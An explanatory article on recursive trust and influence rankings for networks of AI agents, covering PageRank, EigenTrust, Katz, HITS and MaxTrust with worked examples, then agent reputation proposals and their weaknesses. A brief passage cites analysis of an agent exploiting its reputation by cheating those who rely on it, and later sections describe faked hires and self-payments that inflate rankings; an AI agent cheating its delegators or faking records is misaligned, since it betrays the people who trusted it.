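# Trust and influence rankings in networks of interacting AI agents

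## Networks of agents and the idea of recursive trust

A recursive trust ranking ranks the members of a network by how much other members trust them, giving more weight to trust from members who themselves rank high. The method is best known from web search, where the members are pages and links count as trust. Since 2025 researchers have applied it to AI agents, meaning AI systems that each act, answer or trade under one identity. Such agents are beginning to work as buyers, sellers, intermediaries and evaluators, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes, and their dealings leave records that can be used to rank them. The same calculation ranks agents by influence if the records show whose advice an agent followed rather than whose work it trusted.

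Suppose an agent preparing a contract for its user needs a reliable translation into Portuguese. Forty other agents offer one, but it has worked with none of them and has only a log of which agents hired which others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent that has already earned its trust, or try a stranger. When every candidate is a stranger, the log is useful because it may show that agents with long experience of translators keep rehiring the same one. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposal for an agent reputation system, starts from a marketplace of millions of agents, where nearly every candidate would be a stranger.

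### The interaction graph

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with robots. One robot offers to pay another nearby robot to do a physical task. Before accepting, the second robot pays an online agent, which has a wider view of the area, to help it judge whether the price is fair. The errand leaves two records, one of hiring and one of taking advice.

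An interaction graph is a network built from records like these. Its nodes are agents, and a directed edge (an arrow) runs from one agent to another if the first used, paid, rated or took advice from the second. Direction matters because A may hire B every day without B ever hiring A. Each edge has a weight, a number for how much trust or attention the first agent gives the second. "Trust" here means a recorded number, and the method doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent.

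Turning the raw log into weights requires a rule. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed one for people sharing files over the internet in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). Each user takes the number of satisfactory downloads from another user, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and counts any negative result as zero. The user then divides each result by the sum of all their results, so that the weights they assign sum to 1. A table of edge weights scaled in this way is a trust matrix.

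The scaling prevents an agent from giving its friends a high rank by assigning them enormous scores, but it also discards information. Kamvar and colleagues point out that a zero in the table may mean a bad experience or no experience. Two equal shares may go to two excellent agents or two mediocre ones. An agent that has hired once gives out as much trust in total as an agent that has hired ten thousand times.

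The smallest network that shows how the method works has three agents. A gives half its trust to B and half to C, B gives all its trust to C, and C gives all its trust to A.

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| from B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| total received | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Adding up the incoming trust puts C first with 1.5, then A with 1, then B with 0.5. Even at this stage, the order depends on whether incoming trust is added or averaged. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a design for an open network of agents, starts with a local score that is the average of an agent's incoming weights. In the three-agent network, averaging puts A first with 1 and C second with 0.75, because C's second endorser lowers its average.

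### Trustworthiness, influence and popularity

C's score of 1.5 supports hiring C for a job only if the arrows record trustworthiness, which is whether an agent will do the job honestly and well. Trustworthiness differs from influence, the power to change what other agents do or conclude, and from popularity, which is how often others use the agent.

The three often go together, which is why people mix them up, but they can also differ widely. A translation agent might take a million calls a day because some widely used software package installs it by default, and those calls would be little evidence of how well it translates Portuguese. An agent that argues fluently can pull a group towards a wrong answer. A meticulous checker of insurance contracts with two clients a year appears in the graph as a couple of thin arrows.

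Recursion does not solve this problem. If the arrows count calls, weighting each call by the caller's standing gives a more refined measure of popularity, which is use by agents that are themselves heavily used. Further refinement would not show whether any agent is honest. Katz (1953), who devised an early index of this kind for social groups, acknowledged that the meaning of status in his study depended on the question group members were asked, and that the same method could be used to study influence or the spread of information. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), which proposes using Google's PageRank algorithm to assess the trustworthiness of AI systems, acknowledges that PageRank contains no explicit definition of trust.

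The direction of the arrows is also easy to get wrong. In *Spectral Ranking*, a history of these methods, Vigna (2009) notes that a table of who endorses whom and a table of who influences whom must be read in opposite ways. Credit goes to the agent at the arrow's head in the endorsement table, but to the agent at its tail in the influence table. If a programmer feeds a log of "X persuaded Y" into software written for "X trusts Y", the software will rank the most persuadable agents highest.

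One response is to measure the properties separately, as *Internet 3.0* (2025) does in its ranking method, AgentRank-UC. The method tracks usage (how often others call an agent) and competence (how often it succeeds, and how well), then combines them into a single score. Measuring them separately is helpful, but combining them may give a heavily used, mediocre agent the same score as a rarely used, excellent one.

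Even a clean record of successes is imperfect evidence of trustworthiness. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent can build such a record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. They distinguish reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, which they treat as a private judgement that varies with the task. An agent with a high reputation may therefore still fall short of what a particular delegator requires for a dangerous job. Past conduct may also fail to predict future conduct. *Tempting the Agent* analyses the trade-off facing an agent with a valuable reputation, which can either keep earning from it or exploit it by cheating those who rely on it. A high rank that brings in bigger jobs may also make cheating more profitable.

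### Why an endorser's own standing should count

Even if the arrows do record something like trust, counting them treats every endorser alike. Lawrence Page described the same problem with citations in *Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database* (2001), the patent behind Google's search engine. He noted that a plain count gives a document cited once on an obscure page the same credit as one cited once on a famous and respected page. The flaw is at least as serious for agents, because fifty endorsements from agents that nobody uses should not outweigh one from an agent that many careful buyers rely on.

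In the three-agent network, C has the largest total, but two thirds of it comes from B, whose own standing is low because it receives only half of A's trust. A's only endorser is C, which gives A all of its trust. Weighting each endorsement by the endorser's standing brings A level with C, with solved scores of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

Unlike the bare sum, this step assumes that agents who deserve trust are also good judges of whom to trust. Kamvar and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for file sharing, where they expect users who are honest about their files to report honestly about others. The assumption is plausible for honesty but less so for skill, since an excellent translator may not know how to choose an accountant.

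The agents' scores depend on one another, so they must be solved for together; no agent's score can be calculated from its own row or column alone. A's score must equal C's, B's must be half of A's, and C's must be half of A's plus all of B's. There is exactly one way to divide a total of 1 among the agents that meets all three conditions. Irving Fisher faced the objection that this kind of mutual dependence is circular in his work on economics. In his account, the rate of interest depends on how impatient people are, their impatience depends on how they spread their income over time, and that choice depends on the rate of interest. Fisher replied in *The theory of interest* that this looks circular only to readers who do not know simultaneous equations.

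So the circularity causes no problem for the calculation, at least for networks as well connected as this one. The equations don't measure whether anybody deserved the trust, since three frauds who vouched for one another in the same proportions would also get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

### From chess tournaments to AI agents

The idea is much older than the web. Nineteenth-century chess tournaments gave a point for a win and half a point for a draw, and players argued over whether beating a strong opponent should earn more. According to Vigna, the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs suggested a second round of scoring in 1873, in which each player would receive the first-round scores of everyone he had beaten and half the scores of everyone he had drawn with. One could then repeat the process with each new set of scores.

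Edmund Landau, later a well-known mathematician, took up the problem in 1895, at the age of 18. He saw that Gelbfuhs's ranking could change with the number of rounds of reweighting. *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank* (Sinn and Ziegler, 2022) reproduces a later example from the statistician Maurice Kendall. One of six players comes last on points, but his only win was against a joint leader. After one reweighting he catches up with three of the others, and after a second he is third. Landau proposed looking for scores that another round would only multiply by a common factor. He did not prove in 1895 that such scores exist. A theorem by Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius later supplied the proof, and Landau returned to the subject about twenty years after his first paper.

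He then advised against using his own method in sport. Under a recursive score, a player's score can fall when their results improve. If player 1 beats both rivals and the rivals draw with each other, Landau's scores are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so players 2 and 3 each get a sixth of the prize money if it is shared in proportion to the scores. If player 2 beats player 3 instead, player 3 has no points, so the win is worth nothing and player 2's share falls from a sixth to zero.

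Sociologists came to the idea independently. According to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), John Seeley ranked a group of children in 1949 from records of who liked whom, and he scaled each child's choices to sum to 1. The trust matrix is scaled the same way. Katz wanted an index that accounted for who chooses as well as how many choose, and he made an endorsement count for less as it passed along a chain of people. In 1965 Charles Hubbell added a starting allowance of status from outside the network. Page's patent, filed in January 1998, cites Katz and Hubbell and applies the recursion to web pages. The three-agent network used here is the patent's worked example, with agents in place of documents.

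At about the same time, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg gave each page two scores, one as a "hub" and one as an "authority". A good hub links to many good authorities, and a good authority has links from many good hubs. This drops the assumption that whoever is worth trusting is also a good judge. PageRank's single score still prevailed in the market, and EigenTrust also used a single score in 2003. EigenTrust was meant to find the users who spread fake or corrupted files, rather than the files themselves, because a malicious user can make unlimited new fakes. Each user would ask acquaintances for their opinions, weight the answers by how much it trusted them, and then move on to the acquaintances' acquaintances, until the results settled into one list for the entire network.

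In his 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the same method to another circular notion, morality. He defined a moral person as one who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. His student Tyler Singer-Clark computed morality scores for simple programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. When the scoring never penalised cooperation, the program that always cooperated ranked first. When it also gave credit for punishing cheats, that program fell below the median. The program that always cheated ranked last under both scoring methods.

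Aaronson acknowledged that both versions of the score can fail. If 98 per cent of a population are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2 per cent, who are cruel in return, both versions rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. He also passed on a reader's objection that matters more for practical rankings. Google's method works because people have reasons to link to a page other than raising its rank, but if trust statements existed only to feed a ranking, everyone would have a reason to lie.

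Researchers began applying the method to AI agents in earnest in 2025. *The Trust Fabric* and *Internet 3.0* both adapt PageRank to networks of agents. *EigenBench* (2025) builds a trust matrix from AI models' judgements of one another and applies EigenTrust to it. *TrustFlow* argues that agents need a new formulation because they differ from web pages: one agent may be expert in both medicine and data science, many agents publish nothing that could carry a link, and an agent that pays another for a task has committed money, which a hyperlink doesn't require. Payment also partly answers the objection from Aaronson's reader, because agents hire translators to get translations. But this holds only until a high rank starts to bring in work, since a fake hire may then be worth paying for.

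## How recursive scores are computed

Write t for the row of scores, one per agent, and T for the trust matrix, whose entry T(i,j) is the share of its trust that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's score is the sum of the scores of those who trust it, each multiplied by the share they give it, or for all agents at once:

t = tT

For the three-agent network, this is a compact form of the three conditions already solved, which gave t(A) = 0.4, t(B) = 0.2 and t(C) = 0.4. One of the conditions is redundant, because t(C) = 0.5 t(A) + t(B) follows from t(A) = t(C) and t(B) = 0.5 t(A). The conditions therefore fix only the ratio of the scores, at 2 to 1 to 2. The scores add up to 2.5 t(A), so setting their total to 1 gives t(A) = 0.4 and determines the other two.

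If multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix only scales the row by a constant, the row is an eigenvector of the matrix and the constant is its eigenvalue. The scores are an eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. As Vigna explains, scaling the rows of T to sum to 1 guarantees this eigenvalue, so the equation always has a solution.

Kamvar and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of a walk. A crawler looking for reputable agents moves from agent to agent, choosing each one with a probability equal to the trust share. Over a long walk, it spends 40 per cent of its time at A, 20 per cent at B and 40 per cent at C. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes web rankings the same way, using an idealised surfer who clicks on links at random. The equation can also describe a group that keeps averaging its members' opinions, where t gives each member's weight in the final view.

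### Repeated multiplication

For a large network, the usual way to solve the equation is power iteration rather than substitution. It starts from any set of scores and repeatedly multiplies them by T until they stop changing. In the three-agent network, scores that start out equal change as follows.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
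| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 8 | 0.396 | 0.208 | 0.396 |
| 12 | 0.401 | 0.198 | 0.401 |

C leads after one step, A after two and C again after three, so the ranking would depend on when one stopped early, which was Landau's complaint about chess scores.

Every four steps, the error in A's score falls to a quarter of its size and changes sign. The score starts 0.067 too low, is 0.017 too high after four steps, and is 0.004 too low after eight. This happens because the other two eigenvalues of T are the complex numbers −0.5 + 0.5i and −0.5 − 0.5i, and the fourth power of each is −0.25. Both have size 0.707, which sets the long-run speed of convergence because it is the largest size among the eigenvalues after the first.

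Each step takes little computation and memory. *Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) points out that the work is proportional to the number of arrows, because missing arrows need no arithmetic, and that the computer has to keep only the latest row of scores. Web pages had between three and ten links on average, which made the method practical for Google's index of 4.3 billion pages. A marketplace of a few million agents would be much smaller.

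### When there is a single answer

The iteration settles on the same scores from any starting scores if two conditions hold. First, every agent must be reachable from every other by following arrows, a property called irreducibility. This guarantees exactly one solution, in which every agent has a positive score. Second, the numbers of steps in which the crawler can return to an agent must not all be multiples of the same number greater than 1. This guarantees that the iteration reaches the solution.

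The three-agent network meets both conditions. A crawler leaving A can return in two steps through C or in three through B and C, and by combining these loops it can return after any larger number of steps. Langville and Meyer give a test, due to Frobenius, for both conditions: some power of the matrix must contain no zeros. For this network, the fifth power is the first with no zeros, so five steps after leaving any agent the crawler could be at any of the three.

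Two agents who endorse only each other fail the second condition. If D starts with 0.7 and E with 0.3, they swap scores at every step. The equation still has a single solution, 0.5 each, but the iteration reaches it only if both agents start there. From any other start, averaging each agent's scores over many steps gives the solution.

If the network also includes D and E, with no arrows between this pair and the trio of A, B and C, no trust passes between the two groups and each keeps its starting total. Equal starting scores give the trio 0.6 and the pair 0.4, but a different start could give the pair 0.9. The arrows determine the order within each group but not between B and D.

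Afanador, Oren and colleagues describe a similar case in *From Eigentrust to a Trust-Measuring Algorithm in the Max-Plus Algebra*, with one agent that trusts only itself and two others that trust themselves and each other. The iteration converges, although they present this as a case where it may not. The lone agent keeps exactly its starting score, so the result is just as arbitrary.

A single arrow between the groups causes a worse problem. Suppose that A moves a tenth of its trust from C to D, and that D and E still endorse only each other. D and E are now a closed group, a set of agents that receives trust from outside but passes none back out, so it gains a little trust at every step. If all the agents start with equal scores, A, B and C together have about 1 per cent of the total after 100 steps. In the limit their scores are all zero and no longer show which of them is better, although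 the arrows among them have hardly changed.

### PageRank and the damping factor

Real networks nearly always contain closed groups. PageRank deals with them by letting only part of each score come through the arrows:

t = αtT + (1 − α)v

The damping factor α is usually 0.85. The restart distribution v is a fixed allocation of trust that sums to 1, and the plain version gives every agent an equal share. The crawler now follows an arrow with probability α and otherwise jumps to an agent drawn from v. With equal shares, it can jump from any agent to any other in one step, so both conditions hold.

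Boldi, Santini and Vigna (2005), in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, write the solution as a sum over chains of endorsement:

t = (1 − α)(v + αvT + α²vT² + α³vT³ + …)

Restart trust keeps 0.85 of its original value after passing along one arrow, 0.72 after two, and 0.44 after five, so a distant endorsement still contributes, but less than a near one.

Damping breaks the tie between A and C in the three-agent network. With α = 0.85 and an even restart, the scores are 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. A receives 0.85 of C's score plus 0.05 from the restart, which is less than C's score whenever C is above average. C leads at every α between 0 and 1, though the margin shrinks to zero as α approaches either end. The order of A and C therefore depends on the damping as well as on the records of trust.

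The two mutual endorsers now settle at 0.5 each. The separate groups also get definite scores, but these don't put the groups on a common scale. When no arrows join two groups, each group's total equals the share of v that it receives. An even restart over the five agents fixes the trio's total at 0.6 and the pair's at 0.4, so D, with 0.2, outranks B, with 0.129, even though no agent has compared the two. The ranking across groups still depends on an arbitrary choice, but that choice is now the restart distribution, which a designer has to set explicitly, instead of the starting scores.

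Closed groups are still favoured, and more so as α rises. D and E, which receive a tenth of A's trust, hold 42 per cent of the total score at α = 0.5, 51 per cent at 0.85 and 88 per cent at 0.99. An even restart alone would give them 40 per cent. Boldi and colleagues prove that, on a graph like the web, the entire score moves into closed groups as α approaches 1, and the well-connected core's score falls to zero. They use this to correct the common belief that α close to 1 gives a truer ranking because it relies more heavily on the actual links. An α near 0 is no better, because each agent's score is then close to what v gives it.

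There is no proof that 0.85 is the right value for α. Boldi and colleagues call the choice "eminently empirical", and Langville and Meyer warn that slightly different values can produce very different rankings. Testing other values takes little extra computation, because the terms vT, vT² and so on in the sum do not contain α. A programmer can compute them once and recombine them for each value. An order that changes between 0.8 and 0.9 is a weak basis for preferring one agent to another.

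### How many steps the calculation needs

Damping also limits how long the iteration can take. Suppose it is run twice on the same network from different starting scores. Both runs receive the same restart trust at each step, so the difference between them is the previous difference, multiplied by α and passed along the arrows. Passing it along can move the difference around or cancel some of it, but cannot enlarge it. After each step, the total difference is therefore at most α times its previous size. If one run starts at the solution, it stays there, so the difference is the other run's error.

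*A General Setting for the Parametric Google Matrix* (Horn and Serra-Capizzano, 2008) gives the bound as a fixed constant times α raised to the number of steps. If the error is the share of all trust assigned to the wrong agents, it starts at no more than 1. With α = 0.85, it falls below 0.0001 within 57 steps, however many agents there are. With α = 0.99, it is guaranteed to fall that low within 917 steps.

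Many networks converge faster than the guarantee. Langville and Meyer prove that damping multiplies every eigenvalue except the first by α. In the three-agent network, the second eigenvalue shrinks from 0.707 to 0.85 × 0.707, or about 0.60. Cutting the error to a ten-thousandth of its starting size takes about 18 steps with damping and 27 without. A network with several closed groups does no better than the guarantee, because its second eigenvalue is 1 before damping and α after.

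A user who wants only the order may be able to stop much earlier. Langville and Meyer report that in Taher Haveliwala's experiments, as few as 10 steps gave an order competitive with the fully converged one on some web data. That won't hold where scores are nearly tied, as the early steps of the three-agent network show.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust has almost the same equation as PageRank, but its trust shares come from records of good and bad dealings. With s(i,j) for the net number of good dealings that i has had with j, the scaling rule described earlier is

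c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i,k), 0)

If an agent had six good and two bad jobs from B, five good and one bad from C, and one good and three bad from D, the differences are 4, 4 and −2. The formula sets the −2 to zero and gives B and C half each, the same split as A's row in the example.

The formula divides by zero for an agent that has hired nobody or has had no good experiences. It would be ordinary for an agent to work for others but never hire. The same problem arises on the web with pages that have no outgoing links, and Langville and Meyer note that these make up as much as 80 per cent of some collections. They argue that deleting such pages would be unfair, since a page without links can still be an authority that many respected pages cite. PageRank usually treats such a page as linking equally to every page. EigenTrust gives the agent's trust to a set of pre-trusted peers,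 described by a distribution p that has the same role as v.

Kamvar and colleagues use p in two other places. It supplies the starting scores, which usually speeds up the iteration when malicious peers are present, and it enters every step:

t ← (1 − a)tC + ap

Here C is the matrix of the shares c(i,j). The constant a corresponds to 1 − α, so a = 0.15 in EigenTrust is equivalent to α = 0.85 in PageRank. Setting a to 0.85 would base only 15 per cent of the score on actual experience.

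Pre-trusted peers, or seeds, are agents trusted in advance. Kamvar and colleagues introduced them partly to break up colluding groups. Even in a tiny network, the choice of seeds can change which agent ranks first. With a = 0.15 and A as the only seed, A leads C by 0.45 to 0.36. With B as the only seed, C leads A by 0.38 to 0.33.

EigenTrust can also run without a central computer. To update its score, a peer needs only the current scores of the peers that have dealt with it and the share of trust each of them gives it. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stopped changing appreciably in fewer than 10 rounds of messages. Because a dishonest peer would inflate its own score, Kamvar and colleagues have several other peers calculate it. A mathematical function of the peer's identifier determines which peers do this, and a majority vote settles disagreements. This protects against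 false calculations, but not against false reports of good downloads.

### EigenTrust in max-plus algebra

Damping handles gaps in a network by adding arrows that no agent's experience supports. MaxTrust, a method by Afanador and colleagues, keeps the original arrows and changes the arithmetic. It uses max-plus algebra, in which "adding" two numbers means keeping the larger one and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition. MaxTrust gives a weight of minus infinity to a pair of agents that cannot interact and 0 to a pair that could interact but has no trust, whereas EigenTrust records 0 for both.

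An agent's new score is now the largest value of t(i) + c(i,j) among the agents i that can deal with it. The score depends only on the best chain of endorsements leading to the agent, whereas the ordinary method adds up all the chains. The scores rise every round, and the eigenvalue is the size of that rise. In the three-agent network they rise by 0.83 a round on average, which is the average weight around the loop from A through B and C back to A. In the solution, A scores 0.17 higher than C, and C scores 0.17 higher than B.

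If some agents cannot reach others, MaxTrust divides the network into blocks whose members can all reach one another. It finds how fast each block's scores climb, and a block that receives trust from a faster one takes on the faster rate. In one of the paper's examples, the first agent keeps 0.1 of its trust and gives 0.55 to the second and 0.35 to the third. The second keeps 0.8 and gives the rest to the third, which keeps everything. Ordinary iteration gives the third agent a score of 1 and the others 0, so a buyer cannot choose between the first two if the third is unavailable. Under the max-plus rule, the three scores climb by 0.1, 0.8 and 1 per round, so the second agent ranks above the first.

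But those rates are the shares that the agents give themselves. The same rule makes the lone agent in the earlier example, which trusts only itself, climb fastest. A designer would have to exclude self-trust before drawing any conclusions from such an order.

Afanador and colleagues tested MaxTrust on simulated networks of routers, some of them malicious, that passed trust scores to their neighbours. They tried three network shapes in three scenarios and measured how far each method's scores were, on average, from the eigenvector of the final trust matrix. MaxTrust came closer than EigenTrust in all nine combinations. On an unchanging tree-shaped network, its distance was 0.068, compared with 1.106 for EigenTrust. In random networks where a third of newcomers were likely to be malicious, the distances were 0.016 and 0.080. MaxTrust tended to overstate how much trust good routers deserved.

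These results show that MaxTrust approaches its mathematical target quickly. But it was compared with the basic EigenTrust algorithm, which has no pre-trusted peers, so the results don't establish that MaxTrust is better than the full version people would use. The full version already has a remedy for closed groups.

### Eigenvector and Katz centrality

All the ordinary methods above scale each agent's outgoing trust to sum to 1. Vigna classifies the family by whether a method scales the rows and whether it uses damping. Eigenvector centrality and Katz centrality are older methods that don't scale the rows, and only Katz centrality uses damping. In the table below, M is the unscaled matrix with a weight of 1 for every arrow, and **1** is a row of ones. All scores are rescaled to sum to 1.

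| Method | Equation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | λr = rM | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Katz centrality, β = 0.5 | k = **1** + βkM | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Scaled rows, no damping | t = tT | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| PageRank, α = 0.85, even restart | t = αtT + (1 − α)v | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| EigenTrust, a = 0.15, A pre-trusted | t = (1 − a)tC + ap | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

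Eigenvector centrality counts A's endorsements of B and C in full instead of splitting A's trust between them, which raises C's score above A's. The total score grows by a factor λ, here 1.32, each round, so the calculation has to scale the scores back down each time. An agent that gives a hundred endorsements has a hundred times the effect of an equally ranked agent that gives one. That may suit a network where more endorsements reflect more experience, but it invites spam where agents give up nothing by endorsing others.

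Eigenvector centrality also needs loops in the network. If C withdraws its endorsement of A, trust flows only from A towards C and then out of the network, and every score is zero after three rounds. Vigna uses the matrix of this network, with A's trust split in half, as an example of a matrix whose only eigenvalue is 0.

Katz centrality works in this case. Every agent starts with 1 and gains β for each endorsement, β² for each chain of two endorsements, and so on. With β = 0.5 and C's endorsement removed, A has 1, B has 1.5 and C has 2.25. The discount β must stay below 1/λ, which is about 0.75 for the full network, or the sum over longer and longer chains becomes infinite. As β approaches that limit, the Katz ranking approaches the eigenvector centrality ranking.

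Hubbell's version replaces the row of ones with any chosen starting allowance, and Vigna notes that it can also accept negative weights. A record of bad experiences could then lower a score, whereas EigenTrust would turn that record into a zero. However, a bad review from an agent with a negative score would raise the reviewed agent's score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

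### Separate scores for recommending and performing

All these methods give each agent one number, which serves both as its rating and as the weight of its opinions. Kleinberg's method, usually called HITS, gives each agent a hub score y for recommending and an authority score x for performing:

x(j) = the sum of y(i) over all agents i that endorse j

y(i) = the sum of x(j) over all agents j that i endorses

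The calculation alternates between updating the authority scores and the hub scores, and rescales them after each round. The final authority scores are the leading eigenvector of MᵀM, and the final hub scores are the leading eigenvector of MMᵀ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, Kleinberg proves that the iteration converges if one eigenvalue is strictly larger than the rest. In his experiments, about 20 rounds were enough for the top pages to stabilize.

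He used two scores because leading sites on a topic often avoid linking to one another. Honda has no reason to link to Toyota's home page, so the two sites are connected through pages that list car makers. Leading scientific journals cite each other heavily, so a single score works well enough for them. Translation agents are probably more like car makers, since a good one may never hire a rival, while an agent that manages publishing projects hires many translators.

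In the three-agent network, HITS ranks A as the best recommender, with a hub score of 0.62 against 0.38 for B and zero for C. C is the best performer, with an authority score of 0.62 against 0.38 for B and zero for A. A gets zero even though C trusts it completely. If all hub scores start at 1 and are not rescaled, C's authority score over the first three rounds is 2, 5, 13 and B's is 1, 3, 8, while A's stays at 1. Only C recommends A, and C recommends no one else, so A's authority score and C's hub score depend only on each other and never grow. Rescaling then shrinks both toward zero as the other scores increase. A recommends both B and C, so a higher authority score for either one raises A's hub score, which in turn raises the other's authority score.

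In HITS, the largest cluster of overlapping recommendations ends up with all of the score, much as a closed group does in undamped iteration. A specialist whose clients hire nobody else would score zero if ranked together with a crowded trade. Kleinberg limited the problem by running the method on one topic at a time, starting from about 200 search results and adding the pages they linked to and some of the pages that linked to them. Similarly, someone buying translations would have to gather the translators and their clients before HITS could rank them.

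## What counts as evidence of trust between agents

A recursive score measures trust only if the arrows between agents represent trust, so its value as evidence depends on the records used to draw those arrows. Proposals for ranking agents use four kinds of record.

| Edge | What it reveals | What a false one costs | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One agent contacted another | The computing time to send it | The platform that carries it |
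| Delegated task | One agent chose another for a job, and perhaps how the job went | Very little, if both agents cooperate in inventing it | The two agents |
| Payment | One agent gave up money, unless it controls the recipient | Transaction fees, if the money comes back | Anyone, on a public ledger; otherwise the payment company |
| Rating | One agent's stated opinion of another's work | A posting fee, if there is one | Anyone, once it is public, though only the rater knows the reasons |

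### Messages

Fetch.ai, the company behind the agent marketplace Agentverse, builds its graph from messages between agents. According to its announcement, *Introducing AgentRank* (2025), each message adds weight to an arrow from the sender to the receiver. One user could set two agents to message each other endlessly, so Fetch.ai first deletes all traffic between agents with the same owner. It then drops any agent that has no messages left and runs a calculation similar to PageRank on the rest. Fetch.ai updates the scores daily, using the last 30 days of messages. They are one of several inputs to the marketplace's search results.

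The deletion rule depends on knowing who owns each agent. Fetch.ai acknowledges that it has no owner's name for agents outside its registry, such as those running on a developer's own computer, so it cannot tell whether two of them belong to the same person.

Even honest messages are hard to interpret, because a message to a translator might be an order, a price enquiry or a complaint. A translator that has to ask six questions about every document will get six replies from the client, so the client's arrow to it will be heavier than the arrow to a translator that gets the job right first time.

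Agentverse's *Ranking* page now lists recent and total interactions, successful evaluations, completed tasks and verification among its ranking factors, and does not mention AgentRank. Owners can still easily raise their agents' interaction counts, and Agentverse's *Setup Guide* advises them to reach at least ten interactions using "real or test prompts".

### Delegated tasks

A hire is better evidence of trust than a message because the hiring agent had a job to get done. Hori (2026), in *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)*, proposes a standard record for hires. It lists both agents, the type of task, the time and the outcome. The hiring agent is supposed to sign the record, and records that both agents sign count for more. In Hori's example, a travel planner hires a hotel booker and judges the result.

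All the records between two agents combine into one arrow:

weight = the sum of (outcome value × 0.5^(age in days / 90))

A success has a value of 1, a partial success 0.5, a timeout −0.2 and a failure −0.5. A success from 90 days ago counts half as much as one from today.

These values favour busy agents, because an agent's weight keeps growing as long as it succeeds at more than a third of its jobs. An agent with 400 recent successes and 600 failures has a weight of 100, while one that succeeded at all 50 of its jobs has a weight of 50. A client that had used both would trust the first twice as much.

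The score formula is a version of PageRank:

s(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of s(j)w(j,i)/k(j) over all agents j that hire i

Here d is 0.85, N is the number of agents, and k(j) is the number of agents that j has hired. Hori calls the weights w(j,i) "normalized" without defining the term. If they are shares that sum to 1, the formula divides twice, and an agent that splits its work between two contractors passes on only half as much trust as one that hires a single contractor. On that reading, A ranks first in the three-agent network with 0.193, ahead of C with 0.168 and B with 0.091. Ordinary PageRank with the same damping puts C first. Dividing each weight by the hiring agent's largest weight would restore the PageRank scores for this network, but neither version works when failures make a weight negative. For example, weights of 3 and −2 sum to 1, so they would become shares of 300 and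 −200 per cent.

Finally, Hori rescales the scores so that the lowest-scoring agent gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A published score of 0.87 therefore shows where an agent falls between those two, not an 87 per cent chance of success. The lowest-scoring agent would get 0 even if it had never failed, and its score would rise if a worse agent joined.

Hori's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. It contains no test results and was due to expire on 2 November 2026.

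### Payments

*TrustFlow* counts a paid delegation as three ordinary interactions because payments look harder to fake. But the recipient can send the money back, so a fake payment costs the payer only what isn't returned.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by studying x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for each request in digital dollars. The agent asks for a resource, receives a price and signs a payment. An intermediary records the payment on a public blockchain and covers the fee. Over the 280 days to June 2026, one blockchain, Base, carried 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

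The researchers grouped addresses into clusters using signs such as a shared source of funds, then checked whether money left the payer's cluster. In 21 per cent of payments it clearly did not, because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money only circulated inside a closed cluster. Another 64 per cent stayed between linked addresses, which could be faked trade or a platform's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15 per cent went to a recipient outside any cluster linked to the payer. The intermediaries paid the fees, which totalled about $355,583 for the entire record, or a quarter of a cent per payment.

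Weighting payments by amount would make the problem worse, since the clearly fictitious ones accounted for 54 per cent of the value. The usual warning signs don't help much either, because genuine agents also pay automatically, at regular intervals and in identical small amounts, and a legitimate platform may fund thousands of customers' wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues conclude that the main test left is whether the money reaches someone outside the payer's control, but the blockchain does not record who controls an address.

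Genuine payments to known services were also scarce. A catalogue of 25,163 advertised resources led to 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. A buyer would have almost no payment history to use in choosing among the other 562.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose weighting each x402 payment by the payer's standing. In their method, TraceRank, a service's score is

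r(i) = s(i) + α × the sum of r(j)F(j,i)/F(i) over all payers j

The starting score s(i) comes from outside information, such as an address's trading record, and is zero for unknown addresses. F(j,i) is the sum of the payments from j to i, where each payment is counted as the logarithm of 1 plus its dollar value and reduced with age. F(i) is the sum of F(j,i) over all payers j.

In one TraceRank example, a fake giveaway collects $1 from each of 10,000 new wallets, while a background-check service earns $5,000 from 50 experienced traders. The giveaway receives more payments and more revenue, but TraceRank scores it zero because its payers all have scores of zero.

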